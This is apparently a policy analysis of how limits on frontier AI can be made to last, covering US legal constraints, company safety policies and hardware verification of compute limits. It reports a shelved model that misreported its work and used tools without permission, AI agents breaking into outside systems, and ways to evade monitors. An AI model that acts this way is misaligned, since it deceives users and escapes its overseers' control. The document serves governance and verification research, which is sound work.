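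Free speech is a more serious obstacle to a ban on a line of research. Federal appeals courts have treated source code as speech, for instance in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), because programmers use it to exchange ideas. If Congress forbade researchers to publish a training method because of what readers might learn from it, courts would apply their strictest tests. Congress has more freedom to regulate what a program does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order against distributing software that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the order targeted what the software did, not any idea it expressed. On the same reasoning, a ceiling on training compute, which is the kind of limit inspectors can check most easily, would also be among the safest in court, because it limits an industrial activity and leaves scientists free to write about it.

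Even a duty to disclose can violate free speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court found that California had probably violated it by requiring social media companies to report how they define and treat categories such as hate speech. California could reply that SB 53 requires facts about product safety. That reply is convincing for test results and incident reports, but less so if a regulator demands a company's opinion on whether AI might escape control.

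Companies can also object that inspections expose their trade secrets. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that secrets submitted to a regulator may count as property, so the government might owe compensation if it promised confidentiality and then published them. The FRONTIER Act would let developers black out sensitive passages in public reports if they gave a justification, while verifiers would see the originals. This would protect the secrets, but the public would have to trust verifiers' judgement of evidence it could not see.

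Finally, a regulator must give reasons that a court can review. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires federal agencies to publish most proposed rules, consider comments and explain their decisions, and courts can set aside arbitrary ones. A company is normally entitled to a hearing before the government deprives it of property, but in an emergency the hearing can come afterwards. The FRONTIER Act would give a developer notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger was too immediate. The developer could then demand a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could also take the case to the federal courts in Washington.

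These procedures take time and money, and each gives a company a chance to delay. They also make a limit more durable, because a court is less likely to overturn a decision that rests on a published standard and a written record. A later administration would also have to explain why it was reversing such a rule, whereas President Trump could revoke the 2023 executive order on AI with a signature.

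### Legal devices that help a limit last

Some AI laws and bills let a regulator change technical details without a new statute. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can raise or lower the compute threshold, though the European Parliament or the member states can object. The FRONTIER Act tells the responsible official to consider advances in algorithms when reviewing its threshold of 10^26 operations. Such advances are a reason to lower the threshold, but the July text lets the official only raise it. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less compute than the threshold, according to the company's own count, which Kaplan disclosed. Those models would fall outside the FRONTIER Act, and the official could not lower the threshold to cover them. The Secretary could not use an emergency order against them either, because the orders apply only to frontier models as the bill defines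 them.

A law can also set a date on which a power ends. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025 would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems and would fine companies that refused to comply at least $1 million a day. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). One reason to set such a date is that nobody knows in advance whether the tests will be useful. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) describes the programme as a way to give Congress evidence for later decisions.

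How long a limit lasts depends heavily on what happens if nobody acts. The EU Commission's power to amend the threshold lasts five years but renews automatically unless the Parliament or the member states object. The Hawley–Blumenthal programme would end unless renewed, so opponents would only need to block the renewal vote. A legislature could combine the advantages of both by keeping a prohibition in force indefinitely and putting an expiry date on its numerical details, with the old number applying until someone adopted a new one.

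Secure funding makes it harder to cut inspections after a long run of clean results. New York's Department of Financial Services covers its costs by charging the firms it supervises. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, draws its budget from the central bank so that it does not depend on a yearly vote. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024, but in 2025 Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half. Independent funding protects a regulator better against neglect than against a deliberate effort by a majority in Congress to weaken it.

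A federal floor sets minimum requirements and lets states adopt stricter ones. If Congress later weakens the federal law, the state laws still apply. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding their own rules on catastrophic risk, independent audits or incident reports for frontier developers. It was aimed at laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would also have overridden state laws. Supporters of overriding state laws want companies to follow one set of rules instead of fifty.

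In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft that became the FRONTIER Act the best federal safety framework yet proposed, but concluded that it would do more harm than good because it overrode so much state law. In September, 20 organisations asked the Senate to preserve the states' right to go further, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). By December, opinion in Congress had shifted. Hashim and colleagues report that the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would all leave stronger state laws in place. Maloy, the SAFE AI Act's one Republican sponsor, wants to leave room for Utah to set its own safeguards, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

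### Do such laws entrench the largest firms?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The phrase usually means that a regulator serves the industry it oversees. Sacks's charge reflects a common suspicion that established companies ask for rules their smaller rivals cannot afford. Much of the cost of compliance is the same for every company. A testing programme that cost $20 million a year would take 0.1 per cent of revenue at a company with revenue of $20 billion, but 20 per cent at one with revenue of $100 million.

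Supporters can reply that the bills exempt small companies from the most expensive duties. Only a handful of companies could meet the conditions under which the FRONTIER Act requires a developer to retain a verifier. But the exemption leaves a gap, because a developer enters a higher tier only if it passes both a revenue test and a spending test. A laboratory that had raised $20 billion from investors but sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier and need no framework, auditor or verifier, even if its models were the most capable in the world. SB 27 avoids this gap because it has no revenue test. Its thresholds are research spending of more than $1 billion a year and a single model above 10^25 FLOP.

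Speed limits may entrench the leading companies even if compliance costs nothing. Suppose SB 27's cap allowed developers to use half their chips for research. A leader with a million chips could use 500,000 for research and sell the output of the rest to its customers. A challenger with 200,000 chips and few customers could no longer use nearly all of them to catch up, and might have to rent out half. A regulator could set a looser cap for companies behind the frontier, but that would help them reach the capabilities the limit is meant to delay. Any limit that slows competing developers will tend to preserve their current ranking, so governments have to decide whether the added safety is worth the loss of competition.

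### Is the bar for intervention too high?

Many safety advocates worry instead that companies will write rules too weak to restrain them. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

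Critics considered Anthropic's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, although the two use almost the same figures for the amount of harm. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) focuses on who would decide whether to block a model, and on what evidence. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could not issue an order itself but would have to persuade a federal court, which would judge every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

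Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators would certify themselves, with no licence or minimum standard. Companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Charlie Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for safe models, and states could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. If the standards proved too weak, only Congress could strengthen them.

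Anthropic defended the draft as a set of "sensible policies". After the criticism, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the wording on state laws was not precise enough and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other complaints. Hashim acknowledges that the draft's provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research improved on those in the FRONTIER Act. He also thinks Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself from a capricious executive branch that had already targeted the company. That concern has some merit beyond Anthropic's own interests, because an official who can suspend any model could use the power to punish a critic or favour a competitor.

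The FRONTIER Act answers that fear better. It lets the Secretary act at once, but limits how long an order lasts and requires written reasons and a prompt hearing at which the government must justify the order. Under Anthropic's draft, by contrast, the model could stay in use while the court considered the evidence, and an inconclusive test would count in the developer's favour. Both texts share a weakness as continuing limits, because each requires the danger to be imminent. A company could move steadily towards fully automated AI research without any single step posing an imminent risk of 50 casualties, and by the time one did, a suspension might come too late.

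## How companies have kept their own limits

So far, most limits on the capabilities of frontier models have been promises by the companies that build them. Their record of keeping those promises is some of the only direct evidence of how long a limit on AI development lasts once keeping it becomes expensive. The best-documented case is Anthropic's promise to pause.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

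In September 2023 Anthropic (2023) published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments on catastrophic risk. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels that American laboratories use for dangerous microbes. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show early signs of being able to replicate itself. Each level required stricter security and safeguards than the one below. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models faster than it could meet the safety requirements for their level. Scaling included better algorithms as well as more compute, so the commitment would not have become outdated as a compute threshold does.

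Anthropic planned to test a model every three months and whenever its effective compute, a measure that also counts better training methods, had grown fourfold. The tests were supposed to give a warning while the model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level, so a model that narrowly avoided the warning at one test would still be below that level at the next. If the warning came before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training. Staff could resume if they concluded that the test had been too cautious, but only after writing new tests and updating the policy. If the model had already reached the dangerous level, they would lock down its weights and consider deleting them.

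The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and it ruled out the excuse that rivals' models were just as dangerous. It made one exception, for an emergency in which a rogue state or similar actor was racing towards catastrophe and AI could help stop it. Otherwise, the board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic set up to help oversee the company.

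Anthropic weakened some of these terms well before it gave up the pause. In October 2024 it replaced the fixed tests with a general argument that a model was far enough from danger, and early signs of self-replication no longer automatically triggered stricter safeguards. By version 2.2, published in May 2025, a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. The company still promised to pause, but it now allowed an excuse that it had ruled out in 2023.

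### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the general promise. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company no longer commits to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will then wait until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to have one, can make a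 strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic will then wait until its precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind, which is when a pause would set Anthropic back the most and is perhaps most needed. Both also depend on Anthropic's judgement of other companies' unreleased models. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation has arisen, and an outsider would know even less.

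In replacing the old commitment, Anthropic promised to explain its decisions more fully but kept more freedom over what it decides. It publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than "hard commitments", and a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that competitors already pose, the board and the trust must also approve it. Outside reviewers have to examine a report only if it covers a highly capable model and omits information important to judging the risk, and Anthropic's leadership decides whether a model counts as highly capable. The reviewers can publish their disagreements as long as they protect confidential information.

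Anthropic has also begun revising the policy more often. It published four versions in the first 20 months, and five between February and July 2026, when it issued version 3.4.

### The reasons and the criticism

Anthropic's main justification is that the danger depends on what all developers do. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen".

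Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons in its announcement. First, its test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial with human participants could have given a clearer answer, but such trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might not be able to achieve some of the safeguards for later levels. Anthropic cites a report by the research institute RAND, which judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic says it could have defined the later levels so that compliance was easy, but that this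 would have defeated the purpose of the policy.

The company was blunter with the press. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, it cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything, and asked why anyone else should make such a promise if Anthropic could not.

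A company that can withdraw a promise when it expects the promise to become burdensome has predicted its own behaviour more than it has accepted a limit. This is so even though Anthropic can argue that its policy always allowed amendments and that it announced this one openly. Its earlier record is better. Anthropic introduced its level 3 safeguards in May 2025 without being certain that its models needed them, and it says the burden was reasonable. The policy therefore did change what the company did while compliance was manageable, but Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before anyone could see whether the promise would hold under a greater burden.

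### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI kept to a less formal limit in September 2026, when it cancelled the planned October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to push ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*.

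This is evidence that a company will sometimes give up a product because of a safety test. Zeff calls it a rare case, and OpenAI had already scheduled the launch. OpenAI's loss was modest, however. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for the next model, appeared on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation. A company that expects a better model within weeks loses much less by holding one back than by stopping development until it has solved a research problem, which Anthropic's original promise could have required.

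OpenAI also limited only the release. It could cancel the release and keep training models, but a deceptive model can do harm inside the company that built it even if it is never released. OpenAI had a commercial reason to be cautious too, because AI agents had broken into outside systems during the summer, and a product that exceeded its instructions might have driven customers away. A company can more easily keep a limit that its customers also want than one that only protects the public.

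### Why competition wears limits down

In 2023 Anthropic rejected an argument against pausing alone that it later adopted in stages. To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose five equally advanced companies each add one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. If one pauses, the total falls from 5 per cent to 4, and that company loses customers, staff and investors to the other four. Each company can truthfully say that it is responsible for only a fifth of the danger and that stopping alone would achieve little. If all five reason this way, the total stays at 5 per cent, even if each would prefer that all five stopped.

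Pausing also costs a company more as it grows. In a leaked prospectus for its public share offering, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Investors who pay that price are counting on rapid growth, which a long pause would interrupt.

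Anthropic's founders hoped that by showing a careful company can succeed, they would get companies to compete on safety. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this the "race to the top". When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and journalists can exert similar pressure.

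OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and some companies added filters against requests for help with biological weapons. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, credits such policies with providing a foundation for the EU's AI Act and the laws in California and New York. A voluntary practice that becomes law can continue even if the company that started it no longer supports it.

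But the practices that spread were mostly ones that let companies keep developing and selling models. Publishing a framework takes little effort, and customers may even value a filter, whereas a pause gives competitors time to catch up. Amodei also acknowledges that a company influences its rivals more when it is in the lead, but that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. A company's example can also weaken its rivals' commitments, because a rival that wants to abandon a burdensome one can now point to Anthropic.

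In September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators and called on governments to require the same of its competitors. The company has also adopted a 14-day wait before a new model helps to build its successor. That is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei has suggested for legislation, and would allow up to 26 rounds of improvement a year instead of four to six. A wait this short barely delays Anthropic's work, so the company may well keep to it, but it would also do little to slow recursive self-improvement. Amodei still says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he names no test for deciding whether that is the case.

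### Scoring companies on what they disclose

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. These included testing models before release, protecting unreleased weights, helping people identify AI-generated content and reporting what their models could and could not do. The researchers wrote a detailed scoring rubric for each commitment and gave companies credit for conduct they had publicly disclosed.

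OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was only 52 per cent. Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on it, so the other five averaged about 54 per cent.

A zero on this scale means that a company disclosed nothing that earned credit. Its security might have been poor, or it might have been excellent but kept quiet to avoid helping thieves. A high score may likewise reflect good public communication. The scores therefore show reasonably well whether outsiders could tell that companies were keeping their commitments, but they are a poor measure of whether the companies actually kept them. For a continuing limit, visible compliance matters nearly as much as compliance itself, because rivals will not hold back if they cannot see that others are complying. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose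 how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify.

### The White House accord

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a new set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

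- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, meaning how well they do what people intend, during training and deployment.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement and receives the auditors' reports.

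The accord sets no ceiling on capability, compute or pace. The closest it comes to a continuing limit is a behavioural rule that companies should ensure their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. It creates no new regulatory requirements, so a company that ignored it would face no legal penalty under it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, the presidential adviser, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

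The accord had no timetable until the White House published deadlines on 3 December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The last column below shows what an outsider could learn from compliance.

| Deadline | Promise | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | That the team exists, if the company says so |
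| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if published |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | The roadmap |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls | The standards, if published |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet as a committee and check compliance | That it met, if the company says so |

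The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The deadline for hiring them falls a month before the deadline for the companies' own minimum standards, and each company can write a standard it already meets. The deadlines still have some value, because journalists can ask on 1 January which companies have hired an auditor. Researchers had to work out for themselves what compliance with the 2023 commitments would look like.

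### What selective disclosure hides

The public record is reliable on some points. Anthropic keeps its old policies online, so anyone can compare the wording, and OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra. But outsiders do not know how often managers have gone ahead despite a warning from their company's tests. According to Basu, the day after OpenAI confirmed the cancellation, the New York Times reported that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before OpenAI's models started breaking into other organisations' systems.

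The public record can badly overstate how often companies keep their limits if people are more likely to learn of kept limits than broken ones. For example, companies might face 100 decisions about whether to keep a limit, and keep it in 50. If the public learns of 90 per cent of the kept limits and 20 per cent of the broken ones, it will hear of 45 kept and 10 broken. Companies will then appear to keep their limits 82 per cent of the time, although the true figure is 50 per cent.

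Since an executive order in June 2026, the federal government has had a confidential, voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish it. Until he does, a company can say that it took part in a federal review, but outsiders can't tell how demanding the review was.

Medicine had a similar problem with drug trials, because companies tended to publish the favourable ones. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish a trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling patients. AI companies could register each safety test and its pass mark with an outside body before running it, so that a missing result would be visible. Registration would not reveal tests that a company ran in secret, but it would make the pass mark harder to change after the company saw the score.

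## Checking declared data centres

Suppose a country has agreed that nobody on its territory will use more than 10^26 FLOP on a training run, and has declared a data centre with 100,000 AI chips. It will admit inspectors but will not show them its models, data or code. The inspectors must establish that the chips did only what the country says they did. Researchers have designed ways to do this and tested several components on real chips, but nobody has yet tested a complete scheme against an operator determined to cheat.

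### One scheme, step by step

The main designs work like a financial audit. The operator keeps accounts of everything its chips did, inspectors check a random sample of the entries, and then they check that the entries add up to the total. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out an early version. (Chinchilla was a large language model.)

Inspectors begin by counting the chips and noting their serial numbers, which manufacturers often burn into the hardware. They fit tamper-evident seals and install cameras so that the operator cannot swap or move chips unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that countries could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, because this requires access to the building but no new technology.

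Next, the operator commits itself to a record of each job, or workload. The record contains the program, the data, the starting weights, the random seed (a number that fixes every random choice in the run), checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at regular intervals), and the chips and hours used. The operator runs the record through a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one digit of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly find a second file that produces the same one. The operator gives the inspectors only this string, called a cryptographic commitment. They can't learn anything about the workload from it, but if the operator later shows them an altered record, its string won't match the one they hold.

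An operator could commit to a false record from the start, so inspectors need evidence from another source. In Shavit's design, that source is the chips' firmware, the built-in software that controls them. At random moments, about once every ten days, the firmware copies the part of the model in the chip's memory and stores a hash of the copy. That part contains millions or billions of numbers, and Shavit thinks it plausible that an operator could not invent a convincing history for them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a source that does not rely on the chips. A device on the connection between the data centre and the outside world would hash and time-stamp all traffic, and the operator would have to show on request that its declared workloads account for that traffic.

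Once the operator has committed itself, inspectors pick some workloads at random. The operator sends the full records to a facility that both sides trust, which reruns the work and reports only whether the results match. It would normally rerun only short segments between two checkpoints, because repeating everything would take as much compute as the original work. Rerunning 1 per cent of the work of 100,000 chips would occupy about 1,000 chips of the same kind.

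Two honest runs rarely give identical results. Chips round their numbers and may add them up in a different order each time, and the small differences accumulate. The inspectors therefore need a tolerance. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, use a measure from earlier research:

error = distance between the two final sets of weights ÷ average distance the weights moved during the segment

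A small error means the rerun ended close to where the operator's record ended. Choosing the tolerance means trading off false alarms against misses, as described earlier.

The last step is compute accounting, in which inspectors check whether there is enough unexplained chip time to hide a violation. Over a year, 100,000 chips supply 36.5 million chip-days. On the same assumptions as in earlier examples, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 2.9 million. If inspectors have verified how the chips were used for 95 per cent of the year, the other 5 per cent is 1.8 million chip-days, too little for a prohibited run. Under a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP, they would have to account for more than 99.2 per cent. Ten such data centres, each with 5 per cent unexplained, would together have enough unexplained time for six runs of 10^26 FLOP if the operator could divide each run among them.

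An operator might also overstate how long a permitted workload took and use the spare computing time for something else. To catch this, inspectors need to know how fast a given program should run on given chips and how much power it should draw. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved research problem.

Shavit's estimates suggest that the inspections would be manageable for large runs. To have a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of about 10^26 FLOP among 100,000 chips within a month, inspectors would have to examine about 60 chips a year. For a run the size of GPT-3's, about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, they would have to examine 24,300. Shavit also calculates that about 232 inspectors could watch for runs of 10^25 FLOP among 10 million chips worldwide, compared with the 280 the IAEA employed in 2021. He assumes that the firmware works as intended and that inspectors can recognise tampered chips,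 and his estimates cover only chips that the inspectors know about.

### Whether inspectors can trust the chips

AI chips already have some of the security features such a scheme needs. With secure boot, a chip runs only firmware that carries the manufacturer's digital signature. Confidential computing encrypts data while it is being processed, so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. It also lets the chip sign a statement of which code it is running. In principle, an inspector could rely on such statements without seeing the code.

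The party under inspection holds the chips, and Shavit notes that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat these protections. Shavit therefore wants inspectors to look for physical damage as well. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) likewise finds existing features, including Nvidia's confidential computing, insufficient against well-resourced adversaries. Countries that do not make their own AI chips would also have to trust the manufacturer, which may be in a rival country, not to have left a secret way in.

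A location check on a chip depends on the chip's private key staying secret. Servers around the world send the chip signals and time its replies to work out roughly where it is. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. The chip signs each reply with its private key, which is stored inside it. If the operator extracts the key, another device near the server can reply in the chip's place, wherever the chip is.

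Another option, known as flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), is to put a second, more secure processor next to each AI chip. The processor could compare the AI chip's memory with the declared workload, or control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. It would sit inside an enclosure that destroys the AI chip if it detects tampering. Scher and Thiergart judged in November 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

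### How close such a scheme is

Baker and colleagues consider rules on using thousands of high-end chips for several months, and assume that a state is determined to hide its violations. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle confirm compliance on its own.

| Layer | How it would work | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Chip security features | Chips log traces of their own work for confidential analysis | Severe security problems, including untrusted suppliers |
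| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides compare data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware next to the chips |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate total work, and trusted computers rerun samples | Unsolved technical problems, and probably a separate trusted cluster |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
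| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies in what staff tell them | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies collect evidence from people, networks and signals | Other countries find it hard to verify |

The last three could start with relatively little preparation. The first three can probably be evaded until researchers solve a long list of problems, such as how to build a cluster that both sides can guard and how to detect code written to go unnoticed when only part of a computation is rerun.

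Baker and colleagues describe the six layers as largely independent. If each layer caught half of all violations and failed independently of the others, all six together would miss one violation in 64. But whistleblower programmes and interviews depend on the loyalty of the same staff, and the taps and sensors might send their data to the same trusted cluster. If the two layers in each of these pairs succeeded or failed together, the six layers would miss one violation in 16, the same as four independent layers.

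In *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately assume difficult conditions: developers will be able to spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, algorithms may improve rapidly, armies and intelligence agencies will use the same chips for secret work, and a treaty may have to regulate even that work in detail. Under these conditions, they conclude, nobody could verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but states could do so after about five years of serious effort. One scheme they describe would install simple, single-purpose verification devices in data centres and build a separate data centre, checked by both sides, where computers could examine sensitive records without revealing them. They expect verification of AI in weapons and other mobile devices to remain limited even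 after those five years.

Scher and Thiergart seem more optimistic about the present. They think countries could probably verify many agreements on AI even if they had to do so very soon, although most of the mechanisms they discuss still need years of research. They argue that access can often replace technology, because inspectors who can enter a data centre, install cameras and temporarily see the operator's code need fewer secure devices. The two analyses differ more in their political assumptions than in their engineering. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will, whereas Harack and colleagues look for methods that would be acceptable to a state with military secrets on the machines being checked. Even with strong political will, Scher and Thiergart expect it to be difficult to verify that a known data centre is not contributing to a large training run, because this requires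 a trusted facility and they expect algorithms and distributed training to improve.

### Limiting the connections between chips

Inspectors could try to make a large training run impractical instead of finding out what chips did. Scher and Thiergart consider it especially promising to limit bandwidth, the amount of data that can pass between chips each second. In their example, chips are arranged in groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow connections to everything else. The slow connections could carry text but not gradients, the corrections that chips exchange during training. Inspectors would need physical access to the equipment but would not have to see any code.

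A rough calculation shows why this could work. A model with a trillion weights, stored as two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. In a simple form of distributed training, each group has to send gradients of about that size after every step, and a run may have 10,000 steps or more. A group serving users 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, at four bytes each, sends out less than half a megabyte a second. With a limit of one megabyte a second, the group could therefore serve its users normally, but would need about 23 days to send its gradients after a single training step.

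*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) objects that researchers at DeepMind have trained large models with about a hundred times less bandwidth than developers previously needed. Even with that saving, each step in the example would take more than five hours, and 10,000 steps would take over six years. But with a limit of one gigabyte a second, each step's communication would take only 20 seconds, which would hardly slow training. The limit therefore has to stay close to what text requires. Operators would press for a looser limit because images and video need much more bandwidth than text, and because a new two-terabyte model would take 23 days to load unless inspectors opened a faster connection.

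A bandwidth limit also does not prevent training within a group. On the usual assumptions, 128 chips can perform about 1.6 × 10^24 operations in a year. At the sixfold yearly rate of algorithmic progress estimated earlier, in a little over two years that would be enough to match a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today. Inspectors could make the groups smaller, but large models need many chips even for inference.

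*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would restrict bandwidth, chip speed and the precision of calculations. It would also require operators to declare their workloads and inspectors to rerun some of them.

Anthropic already caps uploads from its systems so that a thief would need a long time to copy a model's weights, according to a forum post by Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues. But they point out that inference servers now produce about a terabyte of tokens a day, so someone who could disguise weights as ordinary answers could send out a two-terabyte model in about two days. They propose checking answers against the random seed used to generate them. A model picks each token partly at random, but someone who knows the seed can repeat the choice, and an answer that carried stolen data would look extremely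 unlikely. The same check could help inspectors confirm that a data centre's declared inference was genuine.

### Recognising training from power and memory use

Training and inference place different demands on a chip. In each training step, the chip first runs the model forwards to produce an output. It then works backwards to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward run. Finally, it updates the weights. This update depends more on the speed of the chip's memory than on its processors, so power use briefly drops. Inference involves only the forward run.

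Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine standard readings that Nvidia chips produce once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. They collected 1,404 runs on nine types of chip and fitted a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to tell training from other work. It was right 98.2 per cent of the time. Over five rounds, they then disguised the training, using 20 kinds of disguise in all, and improved the classifier in response. To imitate an inspector facing an unfamiliar trick, they tested the classifier each time on a kind of disguise left out of its examples. Its accuracy averaged 92 per cent but was only 43 per cent on the hardest disguise.

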